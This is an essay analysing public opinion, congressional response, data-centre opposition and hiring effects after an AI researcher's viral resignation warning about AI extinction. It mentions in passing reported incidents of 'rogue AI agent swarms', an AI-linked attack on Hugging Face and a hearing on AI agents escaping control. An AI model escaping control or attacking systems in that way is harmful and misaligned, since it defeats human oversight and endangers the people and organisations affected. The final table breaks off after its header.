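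The first two people are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, their clues cancel out, and the next two people start over. So 9 in 58 of the cascades that form are wrong, or about 15.5%. Bikhchandani and his co-authors assumed instead that an undecided person tosses a coin. This makes the second person's agreement less informative and raises the share of wrong cascades to about 25%.

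Either figure is better than the 30% error rate of someone deciding alone, but very poor for a large crowd, because a cascade of a million people is no more reliable than the two who started it. If 101 people instead pooled their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts.

This also makes a cascade easy to break. Suppose an expert whose clues are right 90% of the time says the warning is false. The first two clues together favoured the warning by about 5.4 to 1, and the expert's clue counts against it by 9 to 1, so the chance that the warning is true drops to about 38%, even if a million people had already agreed with it.

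The theory better describes someone who never read Coxon's thread and concluded from its popularity that it must have some merit. It applies less well to people who read the thread, because they could consider his reasons as well as count his supporters. It doesn't apply at all to Hubinger, who had years of evidence of his own.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, describes a second kind of cascade, which works through memory. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When people talk about a danger, it comes to mind more easily and seems more likely, so they talk about it more. Concern for reputation strengthens the cascade, because people with doubts may keep quiet to avoid looking callous or ignorant. Kuran and Sunstein also describe activists who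 understand the process and try to start it.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an environmental group's claim that Alar could give children cancer, and apple sales fell sharply. Government scientists also considered Alar a probable cause of cancer, but they put the risk much lower. The concern was real, but in Kuran and Sunstein's view the public greatly exaggerated it.

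A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg rightly concludes that the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton. Similarly, his critics can't refute the fear of AI just by showing that it spread through repetition.

### Did opinion change?

Both theories imply that a post on this scale could have changed what people believe. Most polls taken just after it can't show whether it did, because they have no earlier results for comparison. A typical example is a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September, reported in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In that poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, 63% in total. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026)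 presented this as a new state of alarm, but in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), 61% had already told pollsters in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation. The questions differ too much to establish a trend, but the results show that widespread worry about AI is at least three years older than Coxon's post.

The most useful comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked Americans the same question three times: will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? In April 2025, 44% expected more harm. By March 2026, that share had risen to 55% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). It was 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, three weeks after Coxon's post. The two-point fall is well within sampling error, so opinion may not have changed, or may even have become slightly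 more negative. But the September poll showed no shift comparable to the 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026.

This question is about daily life, but Coxon was talking about extinction. Someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about whether AI helps them at work. In the September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for that question.

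YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among American liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. A three-year comparison can't isolate the effect of one post. The split does suggest that liberals and conservatives responded differently to the same evidence, since expert warnings and AI incidents were equally available to both. Party loyalty may have affected whom they believed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found a similar divergence before Coxon's post. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

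Two polls on the pace of AI development show no sign of a large move in Coxon's direction. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that the figure was 64% in a September survey by AP-NORC. The seven-point drop probably means nothing, and it isn't good evidence that Coxon reassured people, because different pollsters reach different people in different ways.

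Support for regulation was high beforehand too. In August, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in the Rutgers survey wanted strict regulation of AI. In late September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Quinnipiac asked about a specific and fairly modest rule, which is easier to support than "strict regulation" in general, so the difference isn't evidence that support surged in September.

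The main evidence on the other side is YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll from 18–21 September. 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If concern did rise quickly that month, Coxon's post was only one possible cause. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development in the days after it, and people who had ignored a young researcher may have listened to them.

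Even people who accept the warnings differ on what to do. When Politico offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Activists who cite the 48% as support for a halt are probably counting many people who would choose a milder option if offered one.

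### What warnings do in an experiment

An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other events in the same month, which a poll can't do. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks.

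The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe. They did not reduce worry about present harms such as bias and misinformation, although critics of extinction warnings had feared they would. People in every group remained more worried about the present harms. Quinnipiac found a similar pattern in September 2026, when 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

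So warnings can change opinion, at least while people are taking a survey. Changing opinion is much harder in real life, where people see a headline among hundreds of others and have weeks to forget it.

British polls offer a partial test outside the laboratory. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Since 2016 YouGov had been asking Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and its *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share choosing robots or AI rose by ten points after the statement. More people agreed with the warning when a pollster raised the subject, but it hadn't become what they thought of first. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that when people were asked that autumn what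 first came to mind about AI, only 18% mentioned survival, essentially the same as in an earlier survey, while 50% thought of jobs and other effects on everyday life.

### How long attention lasts

The distinction between opinion and salience matters more after September 2026 than any change in the percentages. If most Americans already wanted AI slowed and regulated, Coxon had few people left to convert, but he could still make the public think about the issue. A week after the post, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk had surged, and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown had increased it further. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, campaigns on these risks, but the view counts and the volume of press coverage make the surge hard to doubt.

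If a post had a lasting effect, public attention to the subject would remain higher than before after the initial spike had passed. A surge in the first week is weak evidence of attention in the third month. Better measures are how often people search for the subject, how much news organisations publish about it, and how many voters name it unprompted as the country's most important problem. These are also more useful here than surveys of opinion, which measure people's views on a subject but not its salience to them.

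In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to most problems follows a cycle. At first, experts and interest groups are alarmed while the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event suddenly alarms the public, who are also confident that society can fix the problem. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. Finally, the problem gets occasional attention for a long period, usually more than it got before the alarm.

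Downs thought three features make an issue likely to go through this cycle: most people don't suffer from the problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting enough to hold an audience for long. Extinction from AI has the first two, since nobody has yet suffered it and many people use AI or own shares in companies that build it. It is exciting, but difficult to report week after week when nothing new has happened.

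There are two reasons to expect public attention to AI to decline more slowly than usual. AI incidents keep happening, and each one can revive interest in a way that an abstract warning can't. People also connect AI with electricity bills and jobs, which affect them every month. Downs similarly expected pollution to hold attention longer than most issues because people could see and smell it. AI may therefore stay in the news, but this would do less for Coxon's particular concern if the remaining attention is mostly about jobs.

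Some analysts had expected that it would take more than a post to make AI salient to the public. In a discussion for The Argument, a political magazine, before September, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis. One of the magazine's pollsters compared AI with abortion, where polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If that comparison holds, the attack on Hugging Face may have mattered more than Coxon's post, which gave people an occasion to talk about a worry they already had.

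### Whether it harmed the debate

Lichtenberg explains the episode using the Overton window, the range of positions that politicians can safely hold. He thinks the window has widened to include the risk of human extinction.

In Interconnects, Lambert calls the episode "very bad for the AI ecosystem" because it brought one of the most extreme views of AI risk to a mass audience and polarised the field. He expects those who want to build faster to dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers", leaving little space for people who, like him, worry about disasters short of extinction. He also supports open models, which anyone can download and modify, and fears that one deliberate attack using such a model would now lead to severe restrictions on them. He thinks such restrictions would be a mistake, because many organisations need open models to strengthen their own defences.

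Lambert considers Coxon sincere, doesn't blame him, and disapproves of the personal attacks on him. He objects to what happens to a complicated argument when its simplest and most frightening version is the one that spreads. The polls give his view only limited support. Most Americans chose something between stopping and carrying on as before, which suggests that moderate views survived among the public. But Lambert was writing mainly about researchers and others who work on AI, and national polls include too few of them to show whether he is right.

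## Whether public attention becomes law

Politicians have a reason to respond when millions of voters start worrying about something. But a response can be anything from a post on X to a law, and most responses leave AI companies free to carry on as before. Political scientists use the term policy responsiveness for how much government decisions change when public preferences change. Most of their research predates the alarm about AI, but it gives some idea of what to expect.

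### How an issue reaches the agenda

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the standard account of why officials take up some problems and ignore others. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and concluded that three things have to come together: a problem that officials recognise, a workable proposal, and political conditions that favour action, such as a new government. These develop mostly independently. Specialists may refine a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it, until a disaster or an election opens what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so a proposal that is already written has a large advantage.

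Kingdon distinguished the agenda (the subjects officials take seriously) from the alternatives (the proposals they choose between). He found that presidents, members of Congress and other visible politicians do most to set the agenda, while researchers, civil servants and congressional staff do most to shape the alternatives. If AI policy works the same way, public attention might lead Congress to take up AI, but experts would still have a large say in what the bill contained.

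The press mattered less than Kingdon had expected. The media came up as important in 26% of his interviews, compared with 66% for researchers and consultants and 84% for interest groups. But insiders may underrate outside pressure, and Kingdon worked decades before a social media post could reach 100 million screens in a day.

### Whether the public gets what it wants

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page wrote the best-known study of policy responsiveness, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people with average incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population. They also recorded which major interest groups took a side and whether the government made the change within four years.

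Gilens and Page found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on policy once the analysis accounted for affluent people and interest groups, although average citizens' support predicted policy fairly well on its own. The government adopted a change 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and 45% of the time when four in five did.

Other political scientists answered that average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of them, about 90%. On the other 185, affluent people got their way 53% of the time and people with average incomes 47%. Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that even a government that listened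 only to the affluent would usually give average citizens what they wanted.

Gilens and Page use the term "democracy by coincidence" for a system in which people get their way only when someone richer agrees with them. They have a point, because such people have little power of their own. But the replies to their study undermine its popular reading, that ordinary Americans almost never get what they want.

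A less famous result from the study matters more for AI. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time, because the American system makes it much easier to block a law than to pass one. So although 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they wanted independent safety standards for AI companies, that support alone is not enough reason to expect a law, and one could easily take years.

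Policy is more likely to match public opinion when an issue gets public attention. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with policy on 39 issues in all 50 states. State policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, but more often on issues that got more news coverage. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of company takeover rules in four countries, offers one explanation. Culpepper argues that business lobbies usually win when voters aren't paying attention, because politicians then rely on the lobbies' expertise and face no penalty for siding with them, and that this advantage shrinks once voters are watching. Both studies fit the weak version of the claim that the public shapes AI policy.

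### Congress after 8 September

Congress reacted to Coxon's post within days. By 11 September dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), the reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff and included lawmakers who seldom take a strong position on AI.

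The Republican leaders who controlled the timetable in both chambers were much less interested. The House planned to meet on only four more days before the election on 3 November. Its Speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after the post.

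Some Democrats were unconvinced too. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The same lawmaker supported a new committee on AI, partly because its staff would learn the subject so that the lawmaker's own staff wouldn't have to.

The proposal most likely to become law was a Senate bill that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was writing with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it the following week. Negotiators were considering a duty of care, which would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft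 would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

The bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill stalled quickly. On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators differed over how far the bill should go. Five days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the election had essentially gone. By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

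Preemption of state laws was one obstacle. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed it if the federal standard was weak. Dozens of advocacy groups took the same view in a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). A senator could be as frightened as Coxon and still vote against a bill that replaced California's rules with weaker ones.

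The other proposals got no further. The table covers the main plans members of Congress proposed and leaves out general calls for action.

| Proposal | What it would do | Before Coxon's post | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | Thune at work on it by July | Talks stalled in September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks, including loss of control | Introduced in September 2025 | No vote |
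| Lieu–Moran bill | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Already a bill | No vote |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Require public safety plans and override state laws on AI development for three years | Draft by June 2026 | No vote |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Not announced | Proposed in September, no vote |
| Select or joint committee on AI | Give Congress a body that specialises in AI | Not prominent | Not created |

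The Sanders–Casar bill was closest to the temporary ban on improving AI models that Coxon had suggested. It would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). It also had the least chance of passing, given that Johnson and Trump rejected much milder measures.

On 30 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired a hearing on AI agents that escape control and called for a law making companies liable for attacks by their agents (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)). According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October about a package of AI bills. Coxon's influence is easiest to see here, because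 Menin had publicly urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

### After the election

The Democrats won both chambers in November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, while Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that it had been "a major campaign issue all over the country". Both may be right, because candidates can talk about AI everywhere without it deciding many votes. But an election decided mostly by other issues gives Democrats no clear mandate to act on the risk of extinction from AI.

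Even so, senators were still talking about AI two months after the post. The contest to lead the Senate Democrats included a debate about it after Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" to regulate it. In his letter, published on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" and proposed a select committee, as Senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján had done in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, which was an idea from the labs that few voters would have recognised a year earlier.

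One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). On 7 December, Senator Elissa Slotkin went further and called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and data-centre construction (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

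None of these letters and interviews changed the law. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that in late November Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails in the next Congress. In December, bills on subjects "from copyright to kill switches" were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

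A Democratic Congress will have trouble passing a strong law even if the party agrees on one. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

The House had only four working days left, so no post, however popular, was likely to get a complicated bill through it. The autumn was therefore not a fair test of whether public attention can produce a law. Whether Congress acts in 2027 will be a better test, although by then it will be harder to tell how much credit Coxon deserves.

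### Did the resignation cause any of this?

Most of the bills are older than Coxon's post. Thune's bill, which senators might introduce nine days after the resignation, was not written because of it. He had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", and aides told Roll Call that it built on a similar bill that he and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released their draft by early June. As Kingdon would have expected, the specialists had their proposals ready and were waiting for politicians to want them.

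The resignation may still have made lawmakers push harder. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had "breathed new life" into older bills, and that Ted Lieu was again promoting his kill switch proposal. Lieu had wanted such a law before Coxon became known, but he now had colleagues who were willing to listen.

Security incidents are a strong rival explanation. When Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill, they said "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms" had removed doubts about the danger. Hawley also began investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, though he used the insiders' warnings to strengthen his case, according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. The groups behind the letter that ARI published cited both the incidents and "multiple whistleblower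 accounts".

The incidents had happened by July, but the rush of statements came in the second week of September. The incidents alone were enough to prompt Representative Casar's letters to Anthropic, but dozens of his colleagues waited until Coxon's post to speak. The simplest explanation is that the incidents gave lawmakers a reason to act and Coxon's post determined when they spoke.

Company chiefs also called for regulation. OpenAI said on 9 September that it was pushing for compulsory national safety rules, and by the following Monday several chief executives had called for slower development. AI shares fell around the world that day, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, so investors evidently took them seriously. The chiefs' influence would be hard to separate from Coxon's, because he may have prompted some of them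 to speak. They had also held similar views for years and could have picked another week to repeat them.

The executives didn't get a law either. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) says their warnings ran into "political intransigence" in Washington. Congress didn't act even though the public, the researchers and the companies' own leaders were all asking for some kind of regulation, so a lack of pressure can't be the whole explanation. Trump and the Republican leaders opposed new rules, and the people who wanted rules disagreed about what they should be.

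Solender points out that Congress tends to work across party lines after a crisis. One of his examples is the gun safety law of 2022, which Congress passed about a month after a gunman murdered 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A prediction of disaster doesn't have the same force, even when it comes from frightened experts. This is probably the greatest difficulty for anyone hoping a resignation will lead to a law.

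Attention also provoked opponents. On 5 October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Dario Amodei of an "alarmist approach" in a letter that quoted Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Amodei himself. Moreno could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest in a product that it thought might kill them (Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*). Such replies may make it harder for a Republican to support a law without seeming to side with the "doomers", but they don't show that Coxon made a law less likely, since Trump had opposed regulation before.

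### The executive acted without either

The most forceful American government action on AI in 2026 came three months before Coxon resigned. In June Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed the models to return on 1 July. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, concludes that the country now has a licensing system in practice.

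No public campaign had demanded any of this, and no viral post preceded it. Researchers didn't visibly lead it either, although government scientists may have advised the officials who did. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

The episode is a problem for both sides of the argument about who shapes AI policy. The administration, which had publicly rejected regulation, used its existing powers to take two models off the market, while Congress passed nothing despite heavy public pressure. Trump himself boasted in September of "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". But officials can quickly reverse actions taken this way, as they did here after 19 days. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some informal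 testing of models, and that he wanted a law so that the testing would continue.

### Industry money in elections

AI investors prepared for a fight over regulation well before the public noticed one. In August 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments, including money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours a single set of light national rules over separate state laws.

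The model was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a leading critic of the industry, who lost his seat. Their advertisements mostly avoided mentioning cryptocurrency. In July 2025 Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Brown might have lost anyway, because his state had moved towards the Republicans, but other politicians could see that opposing the industry risked similar spending against them. Such spending can therefore affect how Congress votes even if it changes few voters' choices.

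Some of the AI industry's money supports the campaign for regulation, so it is not simply a counterweight to public pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic, a frontier lab, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. One of the group's founders, the former congressman Brad Carson, also runs ARI.

If Culpepper is right, money should matter most when voters aren't paying attention. An industry group can more easily frighten a legislator over an obscure clause on preemption than over a data centre that much of the town has turned out to oppose.

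### Data centres

The best evidence that the public can decide AI policy comes from local opposition to data centres. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that this opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Delayed projects, which may still go ahead, made up $46 billion of that total. Data Center Watch counted another $98 billion in blocked or delayed projects over the next three months, and by early 2026 the quarterly total was even higher.

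Polls also shifted against data centres. In 2025 a poll by the news site Heatmap found that 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre near their home and 42% would oppose one. By March 2026 a Quinnipiac poll found 65% against having an AI data centre in their community and 24% in favour. The questions differed, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

In November 2025, Georgians replaced two Republican members of the commission that regulates their electricity prices with Democrats, after a campaign about power bills in which data centres were a major issue. On 3 November 2026, CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres across ten states. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to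 Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

The ballot measures probably overstate national opposition to data centres, because opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win. But in those places the public made the final decision, and companies with trillions of dollars to spend had to accept it.

These campaigns had several advantages over warnings about extinction. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which residents can observe without having to trust researchers. These harms fall on residents, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Voters could also answer yes or no on a ballot without waiting for Congress, and no president could veto the result.

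Opponents of a data centre also want the government to refuse permission, whereas people worried about extinction want it to create new rules. Gilens and Page found that the American system strongly favours the status quo, which helps residents trying to block construction and hurts anyone who wants Congress to regulate a technology that companies are already free to build. The public could therefore succeed in blocking a data centre but fail to get AI regulated, even if it felt equally strongly about both.

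Local power has limits, though, because a company that loses a vote in one town can try the next. In the post in which he called the AI threat a hoax, Trump complained that Google planned to build in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. If he was right about Google's reasons, the opposition had moved a data centre without reducing the amount of AI.

Data centres did get the attention of Republican leaders in Congress. In September, Johnson was refusing to take up broader AI regulation but planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres, according to Solender. Slotkin's call for a pause in December covered construction as well as models. Politicians who want to slow AI for other reasons may find data centres the easiest part of the subject to campaign on.

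### Laws to protect whistleblowers

Earlier, much less famous resignations may have done more to shape legislation than Coxon's has so far. One of the clearest cases begins with OpenAI's exit agreements, which Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024. That July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that the company's agreements could stop staff from reporting problems to the authorities. They also sent the complaint to Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, who wrote to Sam Altman about it in August.

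In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with senators from both parties, including Klobuchar and Hawley. Obernolte and Lieu introduced a matching bill in the House. The bills would forbid companies to punish workers who report AI security flaws or serious dangers to the public, even if no law has been broken. Companies could not make workers waive these protections. This would fill the gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories had described a year earlier.

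Grassley has written whistleblower laws since the 1980s and might have taken up AI without OpenAI's staff, but they gave him a specific abuse and the documents to prove it. Even so, Congress was slow, and in September 2026 the groups in ARI's coalition were still listing whistleblower protections among the measures that deserved lawmakers' attention.

California moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, in September 2025. It bars labs from retaliating against certain employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such concerns internally, which the "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for.

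The link between the resignations and SB 53 is less certain. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, introduced an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, two months before Kokotajlo left OpenAI, so the resignations can't have started his interest in the subject. Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI researcher, William Saunders, publicly supported SB 1047 that August, after OpenAI came out against it, but Newsom vetoed the bill. When Wiener tried again in early 2025, whistleblower protection was a central part of the new bill, and he added the broader transparency rules later. The former employees probably helped make whistleblower protection prominent, but SB 53 could plausibly have become law without them.

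SB 53 would have done little to protect Coxon. It protects employees from retaliation only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and he worked on pretraining. It also covers only reports to officials and managers, not posts on X. Someone in his position who wanted to stay at a lab and warn the public would still be taking a considerable risk.

### The Facebook comparison

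Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left the company in 2021 with tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then testified to a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. The documents included the company's own research, in which 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Haugen had everything that critics found missing in Coxon's thread, and senators of both parties praised her.

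Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram within weeks of the first articles. Congress moved much more slowly. Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, and the Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it. Nearly three years of attention, strong documents and almost unanimous Senate support had not produced a law, so three months without one after Coxon's resignation is quite normal.

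Haugen's disclosures had more effect outside Congress. A group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effect on young people in November 2021, and two years later more than 40 states sued its parent company, Meta. Courts and prosecutors can act without 60 senators, but they need evidence that somebody broke an existing law, which Coxon did not provide. Even without 100 million views, a future whistleblower with documents about how a lab tested a dangerous model might get further with a state prosecutor than with Congress.

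## Hiring, and how large the qualified talent pool is

Even if Congress does nothing, a public resignation could put pressure on a lab by making it harder to hire. People who now think less of the lab may not apply or may turn down an offer, and the lab would then have to hire weaker candidates, fill its posts later or pay more.

The talent pool is everyone who would apply for a kind of job, and the qualified pool is the part of it that meets the employer's standard. A lab can have an enormous talent pool and still run short of qualified people. The usual counterargument is that the talent pool is far larger than the number of jobs, so a lab would not notice if some people lost interest. Defenders of the argument reply that few of those people are in the qualified pool.

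### Whether reputation affects who applies

Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List tested the effect of reputation on hiring in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They set up a real firm, advertised for workers and presented the job to some of them as socially useful. This raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have, and the people it attracted were more productive. But the work was far simpler than AI research, and the experiment didn't test what happens when an employer loses a good reputation.

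Facebook is a closer comparison. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. A year later, former Facebook recruiters told CNBC's Salvador Rodriguez that graduates of top universities had accepted about 85% of the company's job offers before the scandal, but only 35% to 55% by the end of 2018. Facebook disputed the figures, and its workforce grew by 36% in the year to March 2019. The recruiters could still have been right, because a company can keep growing by making more offers.

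Anthropic probably has more to lose than its rivals, since it recruits on its reputation for responsibility. According to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that many of the company's recruits had come because of "some responsible or positive practice". He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says this has often made rivals look more closely at Anthropic's policies. Amodei has an interest in describing his company this way, but Jan Leike did join Anthropic in 2024 after accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety.

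If concern about safety can bring people to Anthropic, a believable charge of recklessness could drive them away. But a researcher put off by one lab may join another, as Leike did, in which case the industry has lost nobody.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab gets 50,000 applications for 200 posts. If 1% of applicants qualify, the lab can make 500 offers. If 60% of the offers are accepted, it has 300 people for the 200 posts.

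If a public resignation deters 30% of the qualified applicants, the lab can still make 350 offers, and the 210 people who accept are enough to fill every post. If it deters 50%, only 150 people accept and the lab is 50 short. The lab falls short only when it loses more than a third of its qualified applicants.

If only 0.5% of applicants qualify, the lab gets 150 acceptances for its 200 posts, leaving it 50 short even if the resignation deters no one. The table gives the number of people available for the posts.

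| Share of applicants who qualify | Nobody deterred | 30% of the qualified deterred | 50% of the qualified deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
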